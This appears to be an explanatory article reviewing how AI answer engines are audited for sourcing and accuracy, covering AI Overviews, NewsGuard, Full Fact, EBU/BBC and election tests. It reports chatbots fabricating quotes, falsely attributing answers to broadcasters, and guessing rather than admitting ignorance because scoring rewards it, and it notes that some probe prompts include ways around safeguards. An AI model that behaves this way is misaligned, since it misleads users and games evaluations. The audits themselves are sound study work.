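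### Human checks on the judge models

Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, checked how well Grok had split 100 of the overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but Grok missed 273 facts, so it captured 83% of the facts in the overviews (its recall). It also missed a fact in the NFL example, where the overview names ESPN first among the broadcasters but none of the 13 claims mentions that ESPN will show the draft.

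If the cited pages supported the missed facts about as often as the others, the 11.0% figure would hardly change. The true figure could range from about 9%, if the pages supported every missed fact, to about 26%, if they supported none.

Some validations would not reveal this problem. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of a system that writes and checks legal answers, two law-trained annotators reviewed 148 claims that the software had already extracted from the answers, so they could not notice a claim it had dropped.

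Annotators re-labelled 100 of the claims Grok had judged, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98 of its verdicts. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". The two verdicts they disagreed with were among the 40 claims Grok had accepted, and they considered both too generous.

Forty is a small sample for the two labels that cover 89% of claims. If one accepted claim in 20 really had no support, the overall unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%.

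Agreement on 98 of 100 labels is unusually high. In *GANDR*, two annotators choosing from four labels agreed on 88.5% of claims, but the software matched their shared label only 45.8% of the time. It often correctly marked a claim as lacking full support but gave it a different label from theirs. An audit's total for unsupported claims is therefore usually more reliable than its breakdown by type.

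Human checks can't correct for pages that have changed. The annotators read the same stored text as Grok, and the software sometimes saved a page hours or days after Google had written the overview. A temperature that was correct when the overview appeared could contradict the saved weather page, and both Grok and a human would mark the claim as incorrect. This is the main reason only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category had support. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their failure rate as an upper limit on Google's real one.

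Oumi published much less about its validation. A person checked HallOumi++ on 25 accurate overviews, or roughly 75 claims at the average length, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi (2025) reported that the earlier public version, HallOumi, had a balanced accuracy of 74.8% on the company's own benchmark, where guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. Webb says HallOumi++ is more accurate than HallOumi but gives no score.

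### Why the rates are 33% and 11%

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | SimpleQA questions | US trending searches |
| Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
| Text used for checking | Cited passages | Full pages, except social platforms |
| Judge model | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11.0% |

Nobody has run both methods on the same overviews, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the 22-point gap. But the direction of the effect is clear for some causes.

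Oumi checked claims against the cited passages rather than full pages, which must have raised its rate of unsupported claims. If an overview takes a date from the third paragraph of a page but links to the first, Oumi counts the date as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues count it as supported. Checking the full page will nearly always find more support, since it includes the passage. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use text outside the passages.

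The share of unsupported claims also depends on how much text counts as one claim. HallOumi was designed to check an answer sentence by sentence, and HallOumi++ seems to do the same, whereas Grok split sentences into single facts. A sentence fails if any one of its facts lacks support. If 11% of single facts are unsupported and these failures are independent, 21% of two-fact sentences would fail (1 − 0.89²), and 30% of three-fact sentences (1 − 0.89³). The first two sentences of the NFL overview yielded two and three claims, so the difference in claim size alone could account for much of the gap. The real effect is probably smaller, because unsupported facts tend to occur together.

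The choice of judge model is a likely cause, though the evidence comes from other products. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three judge models check the same answers. Grok 4.1 Fast reported fewer unsupported claims than the other two and agreed least with the human annotators. Of 46 claims that one annotator found unsupported, Grok missed seven, GPT-5.2 missed one and Gemini 3 Flash missed none. But *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judge models on 624 pairs of claims and citations and found no statistically clear difference in how well they judged factual support. Its reference labels came from a panel of six models, so it may have missed errors that the models share.

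The choice of questions probably matters as well. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, for which Google may have only a few pages with little detail to cite. In the trending searches, with live-updating queries removed, the supported share ranged from 85.9% for Shopping to 94.8% for Health across all categories except Climate. That variation makes an effect plausible but doesn't show how large it would be for SimpleQA.

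Leaving out social platforms, by contrast, inflates the unsupported rate. Xu and colleagues kept overviews that cited Facebook or YouTube but didn't read those sources, so some claims lost their only support. They calculate that if the unread sources supported every incorrect or omitted claim in those overviews, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That correction is too large, because a claim contradicted by another cited page would still be contradicted even if a Facebook post supported it. If the unread sources supported only the omitted claims, the rate would be about 6.7%. Either correction would widen the gap with Oumi, and so would allowing for weather pages that had changed.

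The effect of checking passages instead of pages would be easy to measure, because Xu and colleagues also stored the passages that Google's links pointed to. Someone could run Grok again on the same claims with only those passages, and any rise above 11.0% would show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

### From claims to whole answers

Most people care less about the average claim than about the overview in front of them. If a share *u* of claims is unsupported and the failures are independent, the chance that all *n* claims in an overview have support is:

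P(all supported) = (1 − *u*)ⁿ

With *u* = 0.11 and *n* = 13, this gives 0.89¹³, or about 22%. The actual figure in the trending-search audit was 41.9% (3,141 of the 7,491 overviews).

Part of the difference comes from variation in length. Overviews had up to 64 claims, and short ones are much more likely to have every claim supported. For illustration, if half had three claims and half had 23, the average would still be 13, but the formula would give 39%. Real lengths probably vary less.

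The other reason is that unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support, and in 64 none did. If every overview had 13 claims and failures were independent, only one or two overviews would have fallen below half. The median overview had support for 93.3% of its claims.

The two audits found similar shares of fully supported answers. Oumi found that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Including incorrect overviews that matched their sources could raise the fully supported share to at most 48%, so the other audit's 41.9% falls within Oumi's range. The similarity is largely a coincidence, because the overviews Oumi checked had a higher rate of unsupported claims but far fewer claims each.

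The share of claims that are unsupported is easy to confuse with the share of answers that contain an unsupported claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues found that 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Xu and colleagues cite the 50–90% as a share of statements, which makes their own 11.0% look better than it should. The AI Overviews figure to compare with the 50–90% is the 58% of Overviews that had at least one unsupported claim.

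An overview that passes the check may soon change. Many trending queries came up on more than one day. When Google showed an overview on two successive appearances of a query, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. On average, about 16% of the pages cited in either version were cited in both.

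## False claims in the sources

In 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based it on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist and listed himself first. Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews presented the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

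These answers would pass a citation audit, because Germain's page did name him as the best. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the claim would get the top label, "clear", as would a true statement from a good newspaper.

Germain chose a subject that no honest page covered, so a search had nothing better to return. Researchers call such a gap a data void. One stunt can't show how often engines repeat false pages, but other people have stronger motives to fill these gaps. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) mentions brands that promote AI-written "best" lists in which they rank themselves first. A working paper by Morgan Wack, which Huo describes, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

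### Known false claims as probes

The simplest way to measure this failure is to take claims already known to be false and ask chatbots about them. NewsGuard does this regularly. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses ten claims from its catalogue of falsehoods spreading online, with three prompts for each. The "innocent user" prompt asks about the claim neutrally. The "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more detail. The "malign actor" prompt is designed to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards.

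In one test question in August 2025, NewsGuard asked AI answer engines whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The quote came from a Russian influence operation, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard's analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation.

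In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May, on ten claims, but the May report is available only through a request form.

It is hard to read a trend into these audits because the chatbots changed between them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate of false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. During that year, developers gave their chatbots web access and made them decline fewer prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Answering more prompts gives a chatbot more chances to be right as well as wrong.

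The fail rate also depends on whether non-responses count as failures. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) gave a "fail rate" of 40% for June 2025. Of 330 answers, 94 repeated the false claim and 38 were non-responses. Counting only the repeated claims gives 28%, so the chatbots had made little or no progress by January.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 330 answers concern only ten claims. Each claim accounts for 33 answers, so one unusually persuasive hoax can move the overall rate by up to 10 percentage points. Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable. In August 2025 the two best were Claude, with an error rate of 10%, and Gemini, with 16.67%, a difference of two answers out of 30.

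My main reservation would be about the malign prompts, if the aim is to measure false sources.

A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has failed, but not because a source misled it. A third of NewsGuard's prompts are malign requests of this kind, so they alone could in principle produce a failure rate of 28%. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends including them on the grounds that propagandists do use chatbots this way.

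In July 2026, NewsGuard ran a test with NPR that asked chatbots a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false claims. It left out the malign prompts. Huo describes three checks on every answer: whether it opened accurately, whether it accurately analysed the premise or sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that passed all three checks counted as a debunk, one that failed all three counted as a complete failure, and any other answer counted as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims.

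To compare chatbots with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one sound link near the bottom was enough to pass. This standard favors search engines, since many people never scroll that far, yet the chatbots still failed less often. AI summaries failed more often than the search links. Microsoft Bing's summaries did worst, but they appeared for fewer than half of the 30 queries, so that result rests on at most 14 answers.

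Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users encounter false claims.

### Before and after a fact check

A chatbot can often pass this kind of probe by finding an existing rebuttal, so its score may overstate how well it handles a rumour that is only a few hours old.

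Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested language models by asking them about a claim just before it publishes its own fact check, and again later (Full Fact, 2026). It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, roughly two a week. They included errors about a fake image of a Ryanair cabin window, footage linked to Iran and Israel, political banners and a council poster. Some models answered correctly after the fact check appeared, but several still gave misinformation about claims Full Fact had already covered.

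The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and they may not all come from false sources. A chatbot may repeat a caption it found online, or it may misread the picture. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports an earlier test in which the overviews mishandled at least ten misleading video clips. Only four of these cases involved repeating the false claim that had circulated with the clip.

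The overviews in that test also changed from one search to the next. This is a problem for any before-and-after design, because the second answer may be better by chance. Asking each question several times before and after the fact check would help separate its effect from ordinary variation.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used old models and accessed them through APIs. The objection about the models' age is reasonable, but the one about APIs is weaker because Wang and colleagues found slightly higher scores through APIs, at least without web search.

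### Scoring the credibility of sources

Another approach is to check whether an engine relies on good sources, without checking individual claims. Xu and colleagues did this with PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings and covers 11,520 domains. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

The sources cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results. Much of the gap probably comes from social media and other sites with user-generated content, which supplied 49.9% of first-page links but only 14.2% of AI Overview citations. The advantage disappears if we count only the links near the top, which people are most likely to open:

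| First-page links counted | AI Overview sources | First-page links | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

(The AI Overview average varies slightly because each row includes only queries with scored links on both sides.)

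The result also depends on the score used. AI Overviews also did better on two other rating-based scores, but those scores add little independent evidence because PC1 draws partly on the same ratings. A score based on how news sites link to one another showed no significant difference.

The biggest weakness is coverage, because PC1 has scores for only 60.4% of the AI Overview citations and 48.6% of the first-page links. Even nfl.com has no score. Germain's personal website almost certainly has none either, so the comparison would leave out the kind of page that fooled Google.

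Even a perfect credibility score would be little evidence that an answer's sources support its claims, since a model can misquote Reuters or summarise a hoax accurately. The category averages that Xu and colleagues report are consistent with a weak link between credibility and support. Shopping was low on both measures, with a credibility score of 0.619, while Health scored 0.737 and had the best-supported claims. But Science had the most credible sources, at 0.769, and a smaller share of supported claims than Health.

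The credibility of sources may still affect whether an answer is true. In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one chatbot and a small number of failures.

### Pages written by AI

A domain score also can't show how a particular page was written. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for AI-written pages by putting 712 real user queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The engines cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 3,056 of those, or 16%.

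Copilot had the highest share of flagged citations (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). ChatGPT's low rate is a little misleading because it cited about twice as many pages as Gemini, so ChatGPT had almost as many flagged pages (765) as Gemini (782).

These results depend on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. The researchers tested it on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and it made no mistakes. They then tested it on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it did not flag 33 of them (31.4%). If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited and raised no false alarms, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23% (16% ÷ 0.686). That correction is rough, since nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16% as a lower bound.

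The detector may still raise false alarms despite its perfect score, because the human test texts all dated from before 2022 and included no government or campaign websites. It might also flag a page written by a person who used AI only to tidy the grammar. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages for a disclosure of AI use and found none, so they couldn't confirm the labels that way.

An AI-written page isn't necessarily false. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, and may be sound. People can also publish false claims without AI, as Germain did by inventing a championship. The 16% is best read as a measure of how much material enters answers without a clear human author. Someone would still have to check the claims on those pages to learn how many are wrong.

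### Tracing a claim to its origin

Counting the pages that agree with a claim is a poor way to check it, because the pages may all be copies. In 2024 the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles that spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard. An auditor can instead trace the claim to its first appearance and judge the evidence there.

Huo reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report that the French magazine *Le Point* had never published. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had amplified it. A page that repeated the video's story could support both the claim and the attribution, so an auditor would have to look for the original article to find the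 error. Meta AI's answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

Tracing is the most informative of these methods, but it is slow. An auditor has to trace each claim separately, often through deleted posts, altered pages or private channels. The earliest surviving copy may not be the first. A dubious origin also does not prove that a claim is false, since a propaganda outlet can report a real event.

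A chatbot's answer can sometimes flag doubtful sources. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. That warning is useful to readers even though it doesn't establish the real number of signatures.

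## Expert review of news and voting answers

An answer can take every number from its source and still mislead. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the cited source, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of those events, so the meaningful figure was 25 out of 29. A journalist who knows the subject would probably notice this error, but a judge model that checks whether each number appears on the page could easily miss it.

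The example comes from the study the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025, in which journalists, not software, marked the answers.

### How the journalists marked answers

In late May and early June 2025, the 22 broadcasters put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose questions on topics that most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories, which took the total past 3,000 answers, but the main results are based on 2,709 answers to the core questions.

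Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Journalists at that broadcaster then rated the answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or chose "don't know".

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with significant issues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sourcing | Whether the sources given support the claims | 31% |
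| Accuracy | Whether facts and direct quotes are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough facts and viewpoints to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear which is which, and whose opinion it is | 6% |
| Editorialization | Whether the assistant added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that referred to the broadcaster's content |
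| Any of these | | 45% |

A "significant issue" was therefore a journalist's judgement of how serious a fault was, not a count of errors. An answer with no link to a specific page also automatically counted as having a significant issue with sourcing, even if everything in it was true.

Some of the accuracy failures were obvious. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Others took more knowledge to spot. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

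Quotes were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quote, 12% had significant issues with the quote. When the BBC asked about a strike by Birmingham's bin collectors, Perplexity reworded one quote and gave two others that the BBC could not find anywhere.

### Gemini and the headline rate

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of Copilot (37%), ChatGPT (36%) or Perplexity (30%). Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

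Sourcing accounts for nearly all of the difference. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so the study gives little reason to think that Gemini got more facts wrong.

Two problems explain most of Gemini's result. In 42% of its answers it gave no direct link, so those answers automatically failed on sourcing. In 54%, it claimed a source that the reader couldn't verify. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini began its explanation with "according to CBC News" but linked to five pages, none of them from CBC.

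The EBU suggests that the request to use a broadcaster's sources may have caused Gemini's false attributions, because Gemini named the broadcaster as its source without finding the pages. If so, people who don't name a broadcaster in their question would see fewer false attributions of this kind. The wording of the request is less likely to explain the missing links.

The choice of question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, as did 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A study with more questions like the World Cup one would have found a much lower overall rate for the same assistants.

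Individual broadcasters reported rates from 26% to 67%. Each rated about 120 core answers, which gives a sampling error of about nine points either way, so chance can't easily explain such a wide range. The assistants may do worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may mark more strictly, but the ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The EBU tried to make the marking consistent but warns against comparing countries.

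### Two rounds at the BBC

The BBC had already run a smaller study of the same four assistants, with 362 answers from December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that study to 37% among the BBC's 237 answers in the later one. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, context issues from 22% to 13%, and problems telling opinion and fact apart from 12% to 3%.

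The 14-point fall has a sampling error of about eight points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The six-point fall in accuracy issues is within the sampling error, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

The two rounds also differed in their questions and in the versions of the assistants they tested. In the second round, the organisers had to coordinate 22 broadcasters, so they fixed the questions further in advance and fewer concerned stories that were still developing. That probably made the second round easier. But it used the free versions of the assistants, which should have made it harder than the first round, which used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro. I suspect the improvement is real, but its size is uncertain. The results describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025, when free ChatGPT users got GPT-4o and Gemini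 ran on 2.5 Flash.

### Reviewers with a stake, and no human baseline

The journalists judged how the assistants used their own employers' work. The EBU is also campaigning for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content, and the study supports that campaign. Reviewers in this position may be strict, especially about their employer's reputation. When Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, SVT called this "deeply troubling", though a reader with no connection to SVT might have considered it careless wording.

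This objection has some force for editorialization and for the line between "some" and "significant" issues. It matters much less for the main findings, because anyone can check whether an answer has a link or names the right pope. Also, 15% of the answers that cited the reviewing broadcaster's content had significant accuracy issues, compared with 20% of all answers. If reviewers were harsher about their own material, the first figure would probably be the higher one, although the two may not use quite the same definition.

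Having a journalist from another broadcaster also review each answer would measure any such bias directly. Asking half the questions without requesting the broadcaster's own sources would also show how much of the sourcing problem came from that request.

A more serious problem is that nobody applied the five criteria to articles written by people, so there is no human baseline. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make the same types of error, but argues that they have processes for correcting them. The same journalists could have rated short explainers by reporters at other outlets, mixed in with the AI answers and with anything that identified the author removed. The sourcing rule would have needed changing first, since a good radio bulletin contains no links and would fail automatically.

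Without that comparison, readers can use the 45% to rank assistants and track them over time, but not to judge whether an assistant is worse than the ordinary news article or five minutes of searching it replaces.

### How an "any of several" rule raises the rate

The 45% is the share of answers that failed at least one of several criteria. Such a rate is always at least as high as the failure rate for the worst single criterion, and adding a criterion can never lower it. The same arithmetic applies to a whole AI Overview, where one unsupported claim was enough to make the whole answer count as a failure. The combined rate also depends on how much the failures overlap. With three criteria and a 30% failure rate on each, it would be 30% if the same answers failed all three, about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if the failures were independent, and 90% if no answer failed more than one. A reader who sees only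 the combined rate can't tell how much the failures overlap.

In the broadcasters' study, different types of significant issues tended to occur together in the same answers. If they had occurred independently at the rates in the table, about 58% of answers would have had at least one, compared with the actual 45%. Sourcing issues affected 31% of answers, and another 14% had significant issues only of other types.

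The rule has a bigger effect in *NewsBench*, where Grok had the lowest pass rate for factual accuracy. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that used 3,136 prompts and assessed 12,542 responses for accuracy, neutrality and source quality. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on at least one of these criteria and that nearly 36% contained a factual error.

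Subtracting one figure from the other shows that about 54 of every 100 election answers failed only on bias or choice of sources, with no factual error. The claim that chatbots get 90% of election questions wrong is therefore badly misleading.

It isn't clear what those 54 answers did wrong. Across all topics, almost a quarter of responses failed the neutrality check, and about 15% cited a foreign outlet under state control. Added to the 36% with factual errors, those rates would reach only about 76%, even with no overlap. So either election answers were much more slanted or worse sourced than the rest, or the standard for sources covers more than state-controlled media. Over 45% of all responses cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank, which could make up the difference if many of those citations counted as failures. However, Forum AI says commercial citations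 are not automatically a problem.

The separate rates are more useful. About 30% of all responses contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average score for source quality despite its high error rate, so good sources again did little to guarantee a true answer.

Many of the errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars, but some were large. Gemini said that health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65% to 67% in Arkansas, when the approved average increase was about 22%. A single wrong detail made a response fail, which again puts long, specific responses at a disadvantage.

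### Experts' standards applied by software

Forum AI used judge models to grade those 12,542 responses rather than having experts read them all. It recruited former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others from both main US parties to define a good answer, then adjusted the models until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. This makes a large test practical, whereas checking a single answer in the broadcasters' study could take a journalist several hours.

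The significance of 86% agreement depends on how common failures are. If 9% of a chatbot's answers contain an error, as with ChatGPT, a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with a perfect expert 91% of the time. To interpret the 86%, we would also need to know the share of faulty answers that the judges caught and the share of sound answers that they wrongly failed.

Judges' mistakes also add up when an answer fails overall for failing any one criterion. If judges independently failed 5% of sound answers by mistake on each of three criteria, about 14% of flawless answers would fail overall. That is far too few to explain a 90% failure rate, but it could substantially inflate the rate for a chatbot with few real faults.

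### Three tests of voting questions

Answers about how to vote take less judgement to review, because an official source usually gives the correct answer. Errors in these answers can do more harm, since a voter who gets the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the midterms. The firm Dewey Digital took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October it had analysed 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

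In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. A smaller group, 5.9% of the answers, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. By that standard, fewer than half of the faulty answers were likely to keep anyone from voting. Few audits separate harmless errors from harmful ones this way, and more should.

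Error rates also varied widely between products. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If the sample included the same number of answers from each of the seven products, the average rate for the other four was about 7%.

An error rate doesn't count unanswered questions as errors, so an audit should also report how often a product fails to answer. On the voting questions that Dewey Digital asked in both English and Spanish, 32% of the Spanish responses were refusals or error messages or gave no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. Spanish speakers could therefore be worse served even if the answers they get are just as accurate.

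States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) examined 402 responses collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February. It checked their factual claims against official state websites and found no errors. A preliminary round in autumn 2025 had found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's.

The rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers recorded omissions separately. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. An auditor who counted incomplete lists as wrong answers would have reported a much higher error rate from the same responses. ChatGPT also mentioned the state's official election website, where voters could have confirmed the answers, in only 39.4% of its responses.

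The zero and the 13.9% don't necessarily conflict. States United asked a short list of standard questions about three states, months before the general election. The October test used wording that Google suggested, covered many more races and included five products that States United did not test. It also counted outdated facts, which presumably become more common as deadlines pass and rules change. ChatGPT was in both tests, and its error rate rose from zero to one in ten, but I would not conclude that it got worse without repeating the same questions.

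One auditor can also misdescribe another's figures. States United calls Oumi's 37% and 56% "error rates" for AI Overviews, but they are the shares of correct answers that the cited sources did not fully support.

### Developer interfaces and public products

A figure such as Claude's one in three applies to voters only if the auditor tested the product that voters use. Large audits often use a developer interface, or API, because software can send thousands of questions through it. The broadcasters instead used the free consumer versions, and States United used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in.

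*AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a test in which about 50 election officials, journalists and other experts questioned five models about elections through developer interfaces. The testers acknowledged that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Meta objected that one of the models, Llama 2, was for developers and that the public wouldn't use it to ask about elections. According to the Las Vegas Sun, which also ran the article, the testers pointed out that public chatbots such as Poe used Llama 2. Both points were fair, since some people did encounter Llama 2, but not in Meta's own product.

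Anthropic says it aims to reduce election-related abuse by running its deployed models with additional monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question). A system prompt can also affect ordinary answers, for example by giving the model today's date. A test through a developer interface may leave out such instructions.

Tests of the public website can still miss safeguards that appear outside the answer. When someone asks Claude about an election, Anthropic's website displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. Software that saves only the text of the answer won't record the banner. The banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer, but it gives the voter a better chance of finding the right one.

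The gap between interfaces could be small. Wang and colleagues found slightly higher scores through developer interfaces, which would not explain a high error rate in a test that used one. But they tested without web search, and voting answers depend on it. An auditor could measure the gap for a particular chatbot by asking the same 200 questions through both interfaces on the same day and having someone mark the answers without knowing which interface each came from. With 200 questions, a difference between error rates of a third and a tenth would be easy to detect.

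### Other limits on what auditors can see

Even on the public website, two people may get different answers to the same question. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT said he had started one, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When VRT asked the same question in Belgium, Perplexity said the main target was the European Union. The two broadcasters used different assistants and languages and asked for different sources, so we can't tell from these answers which of those caused the difference. To test whether location matters, an auditor would change only the location.

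States United tried to test personalisation by comparing a private browser session with a Google account that had a history of browsing content sceptical of elections. Around 2 February, partway through the study, Google began replacing its written summaries for election queries with lists of links. All 79 responses from the account with that history came on or after that date and contained only links, so there were no written answers to compare.

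The switch was also inconsistent, since summaries returned in the private session on some dates in February and then disappeared again. Google, like any other developer, can make such changes at any time without telling researchers. Running both conditions on the same days would have protected the comparison from these changes, but an audit that lasts several weeks will still average over more than one version of the product.

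The EBU study gave the assistants better access to the broadcasters' journalism than they ordinarily have. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but they lifted the blocks while they generated the answers and restored them afterwards. This was reasonable because they wanted to see what the assistants did with their journalism. With the blocks in place, an assistant might rely on weaker sources and make more errors, or it might misquote the broadcasters less often.

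The organisers also had to leave out AI Overviews, because Google often didn't show one for their questions, and AI Mode, because it wasn't yet available outside the United States. Both are now too widely used to omit from a repeat of the study.

Developers could remove some of these obstacles. AlgorithmWatch, which tested chatbots on German state elections, has called for public-interest data and access programmes for researchers. With a sample of real voting questions, stripped of personal details and stored with the answers as users saw them, an auditor could review what people actually receive. Developers would also have less reason to object that the auditor had tested the wrong product.

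## Guessing when the answer is unknown

When an answer engine can't find an answer, it can guess or report that it found none. Most readers would rather be told that the search failed, but many tests, including the free-response version of the BBC-based news test, give zero for both a wrong answer and a report that no answer was found.

### The incentive to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of marking is a main reason language models still invent facts. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI.

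Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen one can't work it out from the others. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how much the model has never seen, an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

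"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

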